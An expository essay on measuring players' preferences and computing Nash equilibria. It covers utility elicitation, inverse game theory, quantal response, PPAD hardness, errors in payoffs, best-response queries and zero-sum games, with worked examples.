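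In a game with ten actions for each player and 100 distinct outcomes, we must find 98 such utilities for each player. At ten questions per utility, that is 980 questions per player, or nearly three hours at ten seconds a question. We would also have to find the best and worst outcomes first. To find Ann's best replies, we only need to find the best of her ten actions against each of Bob's ten. That takes 9 × 10 = 90 questions, none of which involves a gamble. With the same information about Bob, we can find every pure equilibrium.

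The answers also need to be accurate, though not exact. In the coordination game, if we know only that Bob considers (B, B) as good as some chance of (C, C) between 0.4 and 0.6, we can still place Ann's probability of choosing B in the mixed equilibrium between 0.625 and 0.714, which is close enough for many purposes.

In other games a much smaller error can matter. Conitzer's two three-by-three games differ only in player 1's utilities, but the first has a mixed equilibrium that the second lacks. If we rescale player 1's utilities so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, each outcome's utility differs between the two games by at most about 0.011. An interviewer would have to measure utilities to within about half a percentage point to tell which game player 1 was playing.

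Few people can answer such questions precisely. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee carried out the first experiment of this kind in 1951, with Harvard students and members of the National Guard. The subjects could accept or refuse bets on poker dice in which they would either lose five cents or win a stated amount. They saw the same bets many times and didn't always give the same answer. They accepted more often as the prize rose, but they didn't switch from always refusing to always accepting at any single amount.

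Mosteller and Nogee therefore counted someone as indifferent to a bet if she accepted it half the time. They set the utility of no change in money at 0 and the utility of losing five cents at −1. Suppose someone accepted half the time when she had a one-third chance of winning 12 cents and a two-thirds chance of losing five. Her utility for 12 cents would have to be 2, so that ⅓ × 2 balanced ⅔ × 1. As the amounts grew, each extra cent was generally worth less to the students but more to the guardsmen.

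Inconsistent answers are especially harmful when we halve the range. If Ann answers wrongly 5% of the time, the chance that she gets all ten questions right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A wrong answer to the last question does little harm, but after a wrong answer to the first, we spend the other nine searching the wrong half of the range. Repeating questions reduces the risk, but 980 questions is already a lot.

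The inconsistencies could also be useful. Debreu proved in 1960 that we can construct cardinal utilities from how often a person chooses one thing over another. The main condition is that if she chooses A over B at least as reliably as C over D, she also chooses A over C at least as reliably as B over D. But the gaps between these utilities measure how reliably she chooses, which may have little to do with the risks she would take. Almost everyone always chooses $20 over $19 and $20 over $1, so we can't tell from their choices which gap is bigger.

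### Different questions, different utilities

Different ways of asking give systematically different utilities, so we can't average the differences out as if they were random slips. In 1985 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker compared the standard gamble with a method in which the person names a sum of money instead of a probability. Suppose Ann says that $80 for certain is as good as an even chance of $200 or nothing. If we later ask what chance of $200 is as good as $80 for certain, she should say 50% if she has expected-utility preferences. Many of their subjects named a different probability from the original, and when the prizes were gains, it tended to be higher.

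Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that people see the gamble differently when the sum of money is fixed. Once Ann thinks of the $80 as hers, the gamble becomes a chance to win another $120 or lose $80. If losses count double for her, she needs a chance p such that

p × 120 = 2 × (1 − p) × 80,

which is about 57%. On this account neither answer is a slip, and asking her again would not bring them together.

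A second kind of disagreement arises if people don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices in which a 50% chance of a gain counts as about 42%, and a 75% chance as about 57%. Suppose Ann follows this formula but otherwise values money in proportion to its amount. We give $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, and want to find the sum with a utility of 0.75.

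- If we ask what sum is as good as a 75% chance of $100, she says $57.
- If we use only even chances, we first ask what is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. She says $42, which therefore gets a utility of 0.5. We then ask what is as good as an even chance of $100 or $42, and she says 42 + 0.42 × 58, or about $66.

For someone with expected-utility preferences, the two methods must give the same utilities. For Ann, one method assigns a utility of 0.75 to $57 and the other assigns it to $66. We can't say which is right, because no utility function represents her preferences over lotteries.

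Results differ between methods of measurement as well as between small changes of wording. In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six methods of measuring attitudes to risk on 1,507 people. The methods gave different results for how willing a given person was to take risks, and even ranked people differently. They suggest that people may construct their attitudes to risk while answering, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested about preferences in general.

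This is another reason to prefer Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach, which derives Ann's payoffs from her rankings of her own actions in the game. We would still rely on her answers to hypothetical questions about probabilities, but at least the questions would be about the decision we want to predict.

### Experiments that asked for the players' rankings

Most experiments on games don't measure preferences. The experimenter pays the subjects money and treats the amounts as their payoffs. The economist Jörgen Weibull argued in 2004 that if the subjects then fail to play an equilibrium of the game in the payment table, we can't conclude that equilibrium theory is wrong. They may have been playing a different game, because they cared about fairness or each other.

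To find a pure equilibrium, experimenters need only the subjects' rankings of the outcomes, which are much easier to find out than utilities. In *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?* (2021), Christoph Brunner, Florian Kauffeldt and Hannes Rau asked subjects to rank the possible outcomes, each consisting of a payment to themselves and a payment to another person, before the subjects played several two-by-two games. Some subjects then learned their opponent's ranking, and they were significantly more likely than the others to play an equilibrium strategy.

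This suggests that some apparent failures of equilibrium happen because people don't know what game they are in. Someone who sees only the payments in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't tell whether the other player would rather cooperate with a cooperator or take advantage of one. If she guesses wrong, she may choose the best strategy given her guess and still not play an equilibrium strategy.

In *Epistemic Foundations for the Failure of Nash Equilibrium* (2011), Paul Healy asked subjects about their own preferences, what they expected their opponents to do, and what they thought their opponents preferred. He could then test, one by one, the conditions under which Aumann and Brandenburger had shown that players' beliefs must be in equilibrium. Subjects usually chose a best reply to their own beliefs, but they were often wrong about how their opponents ranked the outcomes.

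Knowing everyone's preferences doesn't always lead people to expect an equilibrium. Irenaeus Wolff studied groups who could contribute money to a common project. Each person first said how much they would like to contribute for each amount the others might give, and the others saw these answers before deciding. Most people chose a best reply to what they expected, but in about a third of cases their expectations didn't fit any equilibrium of the game that the answers described. This was true even when people could look up the equilibria.

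Across the experiments, people mostly respond sensibly to what they expect, but their expectations are less reliable. Telling them about each other's preferences corrects some of these expectations, but it may also change the preferences. If Ann learns that Bob would happily exploit her, she may no longer want to be kind to him, and her earlier ranking of the outcomes is then out of date. Experimenters could check for this by asking subjects to rank the outcomes again after they see their opponent's answers.

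### Working backwards from play

We could instead observe what people do, assume that they are in equilibrium, and look for utilities that would explain it. Computer scientists call this inverse game theory. Sprumont's test addresses a similar question about rankings, but it requires us to see every version of a game, whereas here we may see only one.

We learn very little about the players' preferences from a single pure equilibrium. If Ann and Bob play (B, B) in the coordination game, we can infer that Ann weakly prefers (B, B) to (C, B), and nothing else about her. In a ten-by-ten game, a pure equilibrium gives nine such inequalities for each player, out of 4,950 possible comparisons between outcomes. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, so we must exclude it by assumption. Even then, the utilities that satisfy the inequalities can differ enormously.

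A mixed equilibrium is more informative because players who mix must be indifferent between the actions they use. If Bob chooses B two thirds of the time and Ann sometimes chooses each action, her gain from matching on C must be twice her gain from matching on B. So we learn about Ann's utilities by watching Bob. In a ten-by-ten game where both players mix over all ten actions, indifference gives nine equations for Ann. But her payoffs contain 89 unknown numbers, even after we choose a unit and ignore amounts that depend only on Bob's action.

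We can make progress if the game's structure leaves fewer numbers to find. Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers studied such games in *Inverse Game Theory* (2015). They assume that we know how often each action profile occurs and that play is in correlated equilibrium. This generalises Nash equilibrium by letting players' actions depend on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, where nobody wants to depart from what their part of the signal suggests. For given frequencies, a player's average gain from switching is a weighted sum of her unknown payoffs. We can therefore use linear programming to look for payoffs that make every such gain zero or less, which is fast if there aren't too many profiles.

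But there are often too many profiles to list. If 100 drivers each choose between two roads, there are 2¹⁰⁰. In a congestion game, a driver's travel time depends only on the road and the number of cars on it, so 200 numbers describe the whole game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to find suitable utilities efficiently in games like this, without listing the profiles. They also show that the problem is NP-hard in general if we don't know the game's structure, for example which players affect which others.

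Utilities that fit the observed play may not be the players' actual utilities. Suppose 60 drivers take the motorway and 40 take the back road, and each wants the shortest journey. If this is an equilibrium, the motorway with 60 cars is no slower than the back road with 41, and the back road with 40 cars is no slower than the motorway with 61. We can't infer how long either journey would take on an empty road, or what would happen if the council closed a lane. To find out, we would need to see how drivers behave when conditions change, or assume travel times follow some simple formula.

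Econometricians have the same problem when they estimate firms' profits from the markets those firms enter. They often look for something that affects one firm's profits but not its rival's, such as the market's distance from that firm's headquarters. In our example, we could change Bob's payoffs without changing Ann's. If he then chooses B more or less often, we can see how Ann responds to the change in his play.

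This works best if Ann sometimes makes mistakes. If she always chose the better action, we would learn only which one it was. In the quantal response equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always, and each responds to the others' actual behaviour. In its most common form,

ln(chance of B ÷ chance of C) = λ × (average gain from choosing B instead of C),

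where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Let g be Ann's gain from matching when Bob chooses B, and h her gain from matching when he chooses C. Suppose she chooses B 69% of the time when Bob chooses it 80% of the time, and 27% of the time when he chooses it 50% of the time. The left-hand side is then about 0.8 in the first case and −1 in the second, so

0.8 = 0.8λg − 0.2λh and −1 = 0.5λg − 0.5λh.

The solution is λg = 2 and λh = 4, so h is twice g, as in the original payoff table. We can't separate λ from the size of the payoffs, but we don't need to, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If Ann and Bob each had ten actions, we would have to see Ann play against at least ten different mixtures of Bob's actions.

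Junyi Liao and colleagues have recently applied the same idea to zero-sum games, in which both players' behaviour depends on a single table of payoffs. One quantal response equilibrium of a ten-by-ten game still gives only 18 equations for the 99 differences in the table. They therefore assume that a smaller number of known features determines the payoffs.

All these estimates depend on the formula for mistakes. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that if mistakes can follow any pattern, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game, whatever the payoffs. For example, if Ann chooses B more often than our formula predicts, she may value (B, B) more than we thought, or she may be more likely to choose B by mistake.

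## Computing equilibria from payoffs and from comparisons

Even if the interviews produce a payoff table in which every number is exactly right, finding the equilibria of a large game can still be hard.

### What the standard methods need

The most direct method is support enumeration. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions it uses. We guess a support for each player and look for probabilities that make each player indifferent among the actions in their own support. If a probability comes out negative, or a player would do better with an action outside their support, the guess was wrong and we try another.

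For example, suppose Ann inspects tickets on a tram and Bob decides whether to pay.

| Ticket game | Bob: Pay | Bob: Dodge |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Check** | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Ann: Rest** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Each player has three possible supports, so there are nine pairs to try. In four of them neither player mixes, and each fails because somebody wants to switch. In another four only one player mixes. If Bob always pays, for instance, Ann mixes only if she is indifferent between Check and Rest, but Check gives her 1 and Rest gives her 2. The other three fail in the same way. That leaves the case in which both mix. If Bob pays with probability q, Ann is indifferent when

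q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = q × 2, which gives q = ¾.

If Ann checks with probability p, Bob is indifferent when 2 = 3 × (1 − p), so p = ⅓.

We needed the sizes of the payoffs only in this last case. We could have ruled out the other eight just by knowing which action each player prefers against each of the other player's actions. Even in the last case, only a ratio matters. Ann gains 3 by checking a dodger and loses 1 by checking a payer, so Bob must pay three times as often as he dodges.

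Support enumeration becomes slow as the number of actions grows. With ten actions, each player has 1,023 possible supports, which makes over a million pairs to check. Unless the payoffs contain certain coincidences, both players use the same number of actions in equilibrium, which reduces the number of pairs to 184,755. With 20 actions each, the same restriction still leaves about 138 billion pairs.

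Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a cleverer method in 1964, which follows a path to an equilibrium. In the ticket game, we can start with Ann checking everybody. Bob's best reply is to pay, and Ann's best reply to that is to rest. So we lower her chance of checking to ⅓, where Bob is just as happy to dodge. We then lower his chance of paying to ¾, where Ann is just as happy to check, and these two chances form an equilibrium. The method needs the payoffs to calculate where each leg of the path ends. It always reaches an equilibrium, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel found games in which the number of legs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

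Zero-sum games are much easier. Ann can look for the mixed strategy that does best in the worst case, by choosing probabilities p(a) that make v as large as possible while

the sum over a of p(a) × u(a, s) ≥ v for every action s of Bob's.

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of actions. Bob solves a corresponding problem, and the two solutions form an equilibrium. In uneven pennies, if we treat the ranks as payoffs, the players' payoffs always add up to 5, so the same method works as when they add up to zero. If Ann plays Top with probability t, she averages 1 + 3t against Left and 3 − t against Right. The smaller of these is highest at t = ½, as before.

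Linear programming can also find an equilibrium quickly in some games with more players. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, covers such games, in which pairs of players play separate two-player games and everybody's payoffs add up to zero. Different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs, which never happens in two-player zero-sum games.

### Pure equilibria from 180 comparisons

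As we saw, finding the best replies in a ten-by-ten game takes 90 comparisons for Ann and another 90 for Bob. If their preferences are strict, or if they can report ties, these 180 comparisons are enough to find every pure equilibrium or show that there is none. Ranking all 100 profiles could take each player at least 525 comparisons.

*How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly 2010) makes the contrast with mixed equilibria precise for payoffs that we can only approximate. Finding a pure equilibrium requires only comparisons. Finding a mixed one also requires a kind of division that comparisons cannot replace, in which the divisor might be zero. In the ticket game, we divided 3 by 3 + 1 to get Bob's probability. If Ann were indifferent whatever Bob did, we would be dividing 0 by 0, and any probability would work.

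With many players, there may be too many comparisons to make. In the earlier example of 100 drivers and two roads, a driver faces 2⁹⁹ combinations of the others' choices, but 100 comparisons are enough if she cares only about how many others take each road.

### Why mixed equilibria are hard to find

Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. These problems can be pictured as a search through a network of one-way roads too large to draw. Each junction has at most one road in and one road out, and we can look both up. We know one junction where a route begins. That route must end somewhere, because it can't go on forever or run back into itself. The task is to find another junction where a route begins or ends. We could follow the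 route from the start, but that might take longer than the age of the universe.

Lemke and Howson's path is a road of this kind, so finding an equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to PPAD. Surprisingly, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in 2005 how to turn any such road network into a four-player game in which even an approximate equilibrium leads to an end of a road. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon did the same with two players. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would solve every problem in the class quickly. Crook and Pauly report that it is widely believed that no such method exists.

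With three or more players, an exact equilibrium can be hard to write down because its probabilities may be irrational, even when all the payoffs are whole numbers. Suppose three flatmates each hope that somebody will call the plumber. Everyone gets 2 if anybody calls, and each caller loses 1. If each of the others stays silent with probability q, calling is worth 1 and silence is worth 2 × (1 − q²). In the equilibrium where all three mix in the same way, these are equal, so q² = ½ and q is 1/√2, which is irrational. The game also has simpler equilibria, such as one person always calling. But in 1951 Nash worked out a simplified poker game for three people whose only equilibrium involves √321.

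In a two-player game, the equations for a given pair of supports are linear, so a game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three players, expected payoffs involve products of the other players' probabilities, so the equations are polynomial instead of linear. According to Crook and Pauly, finding an exact equilibrium is then complete for the class FIXP, and the PPAD result applies only to approximate equilibria.

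The evidence for hardness is that many people have looked for fast methods for PPAD problems without finding any. This evidence is weaker now that OpenAI's AI has solved a batch of old problems, in autumn 2026, some of which Gasarch (2026) describes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. If P = NP, equilibria would be easy to find, at least approximately, because we can check a proposed equilibrium quickly. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Even if P ≠ NP, a fast method for finding equilibria could exist.

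Some game theorists think that computational difficulty counts against equilibrium as a theory of behaviour. If people can each work out their part of an equilibrium, a computer that imitates them all should find it quickly. This is a good reason to doubt that players calculate mixed equilibria in very large games. The argument has little force for a ten-by-ten game, which a laptop solves almost instantly. Learning the payoffs of a game that size takes far longer, since the standard gamble took 980 questions for each player.

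In other games the payoffs are obvious but an equilibrium is hard to compute. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) studies games whose players care only about where they finish. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero. If each player only wants to win, their attitudes to risk don't matter, as in Matching Pennies, and we can write 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The paper proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games of this kind with three or more players. With two players these games are zero-sum, so linear programming solves them.

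Linear programming can also compute what a player can guarantee against any number of opponents. Alice can guarantee an even chance of winning by tossing a coin, because exactly one of her two actions wins whatever the others do. But if every player uses their safest strategy, the result need not be an equilibrium.

### When the payoffs are slightly wrong

In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Suppose each payoff in our table is wrong by at most e, and we compute an exact equilibrium from the table. We may have overvalued Ann's strategy by e and undervalued an alternative by e, so she might gain up to 2e by switching in the real game. The equilibrium we computed is therefore a 2e-approximate equilibrium of the real game.

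An approximate equilibrium can be far from any exact one. For example, if the players use the mixed equilibrium of Conitzer's first three-by-three game in the second game, player 1 would gain only 0.05 by switching, on payoffs of about 8.5. But the second game's only exact equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), in which neither player uses any of the actions they used in the mixed equilibrium.

*A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) gives an example in which errors greatly reduce both players' payoffs.

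| | Real: Left | Real: Right | Mistaken: Left | Mistaken: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −10, −10 | 9, −9 | −10, −10 | 9, −11 |
| **Down** | −9, 9 | 10, 10 | −11, 9 | 8, 8 |

No payoff is wrong by more than 2. The real game has one equilibrium, (Down, Right), where both players get 10. The only equilibrium of the mistaken game is (Up, Left), where both get −10. In the real game, (Up, Left) is a 1-approximate equilibrium, because each player could gain only 1 by switching alone.

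The errors matter so much here because they reverse every comparison between a player's own actions. In the real game, Down is always better than Up and Right is always better than Left. If we had asked the players directly which action was better, they might have answered correctly, and we would have found (Down, Right) without any payoffs. But someone who can't judge payoffs to within 2 may also misjudge which of two actions is better when their payoffs differ by only 1.

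Only a pure equilibrium can survive every possible set of errors up to ε, because the smallest error can end the indifference that a mixed equilibrium depends on. Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that a pure equilibrium survives exactly when each player would lose at least 2ε by switching to any other action. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, (Fink, Fink) survives errors of up to ½. In the coordination game, (B, B) survives errors of up to ½ and (C, C) up to 1. Rankings alone are enough to identify these equilibria, but not to work out how much error they survive.

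In zero-sum games, small errors in the payoffs do little harm. If each error is at most ε, and both the real and the mistaken game are zero-sum, the payoff that Ann can guarantee herself changes by at most ε. If she works out her strategy from the mistaken table, she still guarantees herself a payoff within 2ε of the most she could have guaranteed using the real one.

Payoffs may also be wrong because somebody lied about them. Procaccia and Rosenschein give the following game.

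| Lying game | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Player 1 always prefers Down, so the only equilibrium is (Down, Left), where both get 1. But suppose player 1 convinces player 2 that Down is worth −1 to player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then expects Up and chooses Right, and player 1 plays Down and gets 2. Player 1 only had to lie about which action they prefer, so asking for comparisons instead of numbers would not have prevented this.

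### Asking for best replies

If we can't ask players for reliable numbers, we could describe an opponent's mixed strategy and ask for the best action against it. In the ticket game, we might ask Ann what she would do if half the passengers paid, and she would say Check. If 90% paid, she would rest. By halving the range each time, we can find the fraction at which she switches, to within a thousandth, in about ten questions. Another ten questions to Bob give us the rest of the equilibrium. Gilboa and Schmeidler begin with similar questions, but here Ann names only her favourite action under each belief.

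Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío (2018), in *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries*, study how many such questions we need. They show that no finite number is enough to guarantee an exact equilibrium, even when each player has only two actions, because the point where Ann changes her mind could always lie between the points we have tried. If Ann could tell us her exact payoffs, a finite number of questions would be enough.

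With more actions, we have to search in more dimensions. If Bob has three actions, we can draw his mixed strategies as points in a triangle. Ann's best replies divide the triangle into regions, one for each action that is sometimes best. If Check is best at two points, expected utility implies that it is also best everywhere on the line between them. So we can infer Ann's best reply at some points we haven't asked about, and we can keep asking until every point in the triangle is close to one where we know her best reply.

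We then assign each remaining point the best reply at the nearest known point. Ann's expected payoffs change only slightly over a short distance, so these replies are nearly best. Kakutani's theorem gives a pair of mixed strategies that use only such replies, and this pair is an approximate equilibrium. If one player has a small, fixed number of actions, the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of actions the other player has and the number of decimal places we want.

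The argument about regions breaks down with more than two players, because the others' joint behaviour involves products of their probabilities. Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío give a simple method for that case, with a limit on the number of questions that grows in proportion to

n × (nk/ε)ⁿᵏ

for n players with k actions each. For three players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 140 billion.

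We can't generally recover the players' utilities from their best replies. If an action is never a best reply, we can't tell whether it is slightly worse than the others or disastrous. We can find an equilibrium without knowing this, but to call a result an approximate equilibrium, we must know how much a player could still gain by changing strategy. Goldberg and Marmolejo-Cossío therefore assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Without a scale for payoffs, we could report only how accurately we have located the points where players' best replies change.

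Ann's answers also contain more information than her ranking of the outcomes. When she says what she would do if half the passengers paid, she is choosing between lotteries. She can answer best-reply questions without naming numbers, but she still has to decide which risks she would take.

Players could also find an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best reply to how often the other has chosen each action so far. The method requires only best replies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' frequencies approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, though sometimes very slowly. In other games, the frequencies may never converge. Lloyd Shapley designed the three-action game mentioned earlier, with its cycle of six profiles, to show this.

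### Learning from noisy rankings

In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask what we can learn if players only rank their actions after each round. In one version, a player ranks her actions by how well each does against the others' current strategies, but makes random mistakes. If she compares two actions, her mistakes follow the formula from quantal response equilibrium, with 1/τ in place of λ, so a higher τ means noisier rankings. To rank more than two, she picks the first action in this way, then the second from those left, and so on.

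We can estimate the gaps between payoffs by counting how often Ann ranks the options wrongly. With τ = 1, if she ranks Check first 73% of the time, its payoff must be higher by about 1, and if she does so 88% of the time, by about 2. We can then give these estimates to any of several standard learning algorithms designed for numerical payoffs.

As before, we would learn nothing about the gap if Ann never made mistakes. In the limit that Liu and colleagues prove for the estimation error, the noise appears in the factor

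τ × (e^(1/τ) + 1)².

This is about 14 when τ = 1 and about 49 million when τ = 0.1. Very noisy rankings are uninformative too, because they hardly depend on the payoffs. So the method works best when people's rankings are moderately noisy and the amount of noise is predictable.

It also requires payoffs to change slowly from round to round. Suppose action a does better than action b in two rounds out of three. If the gaps are always the same size, Ann should choose a. If b wins by three times as much as a does, she should choose b. Without mistakes, the rankings are the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues prove that when payoffs can change arbitrarily and the noise is low, no algorithm can reliably do almost as well as the best single action. In a repeated game, they avoid this problem by having all players adjust their strategies gradually.

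If all the players use these methods, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over action profiles such that no player would do better by ignoring it and always choosing the same action. It is weaker than Nash equilibrium because the players' choices can be correlated, and a player who is told which action to take may prefer a different one. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues extend this result to their games with more players.

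The number of rankings is another obstacle. The paper's experiments run for ten million rounds with ten actions per player, which is plausible for a website with many users but not for an interview with Ann. One application is a service that chooses a language model to answer a user's questions and learns from the user's rankings of the answers. Liu and colleagues simulated the users with a program that scores answers, so the simulation doesn't show that real people's mistakes follow the formula.

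They also consider a player who ranks her actions by their average payoffs over all the rounds so far. If she ranks them without mistakes, her top action is a best reply to how the others have played on average, and choosing it every round is fictitious play. So error-free rankings can lead to an equilibrium in some games, even though they don't show how large the gaps between payoffs are.

### When the players are exactly opposed

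Linear programming finds equilibria quickly in zero-sum games, so it would be useful to recognise such games from the players' preferences. We found earlier that opposite rankings of the pure profiles are not enough to identify a zero-sum game, because the players may still rank some gambles the same way.

Adler and colleagues prove that a game is zero-sum after rescaling if the players have opposite preferences over the lotteries they can produce by mixing independently. This condition is weaker than having opposite preferences over all lotteries, since independent mixing can't produce some of them. For example, it can't produce an even chance of (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), because the players would sometimes end up at the other two profiles.

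To prove this, we rescale Ann's payoffs so that her best outcome is worth 1 and her worst 0, and Bob's losses so that his worst outcome is a loss of 1 and his best a loss of 0. Since Ann and Bob are opposed, Ann's best outcome is Bob's worst. We want to show that the two rescaled tables are identical.

Suppose the tables differ, and take the profile where they differ most. If we gradually shift both players' probabilities from Ann's worst outcome to her best, we reach a pair of mixed strategies that she likes exactly as much as this profile. Bob must also be indifferent between this pair and the profile, so the average difference between the tables under the mixed strategies equals the largest difference. But the mixed strategies sometimes lead to Ann's best outcome, where the tables agree, so the average must be smaller. This is a contradiction, so the tables are identical.

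Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem to games with infinitely many strategies. In one of their proofs, they take three profiles at a time and apply the earlier theorem to a game that contains them and has at most three actions per player. Any two profiles that Ann ranks differently determine how to convert her payoffs into Bob's, and any third profile must follow the same rule.

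If we know that the players are opposed in this way, we have to measure only one player's utilities. In uneven pennies, the players' rankings are exactly opposite. Let (Top, Left) be worth 1 to Ann and (Bottom, Left) 0, and suppose we find that (Bottom, Right) is worth x and (Top, Right) is worth y. If Bob is also opposed to her about lotteries, then in equilibrium

Ann plays Top with probability x/(1 + x − y), and Bob plays Left with probability (x − y)/(1 + x − y).

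With x = ⅔ and y = ⅓, these are ½ and ¼, as we found from the ranks. With x = 0.9 and y = 0.8, they are about 82% and 9%. So we still need numbers, but two instead of four.

We can also check whether Bob is opposed to Ann without measuring his utilities from scratch. Suppose Ann is indifferent between (Bottom, Right) and a lottery that gives (Top, Left) with 90% probability and (Bottom, Left) otherwise. We ask Bob whether he is indifferent too, then do the same for (Top, Right) and the lottery Ann considers equally good. If he says no to either question, the game is not zero-sum.

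People with opposite rankings often fail this test, for instance if both would rather have a draw than gamble on winning or losing. If the game can end only in a win or a loss, they always pass, because whatever raises Ann's chance of winning lowers Bob's.
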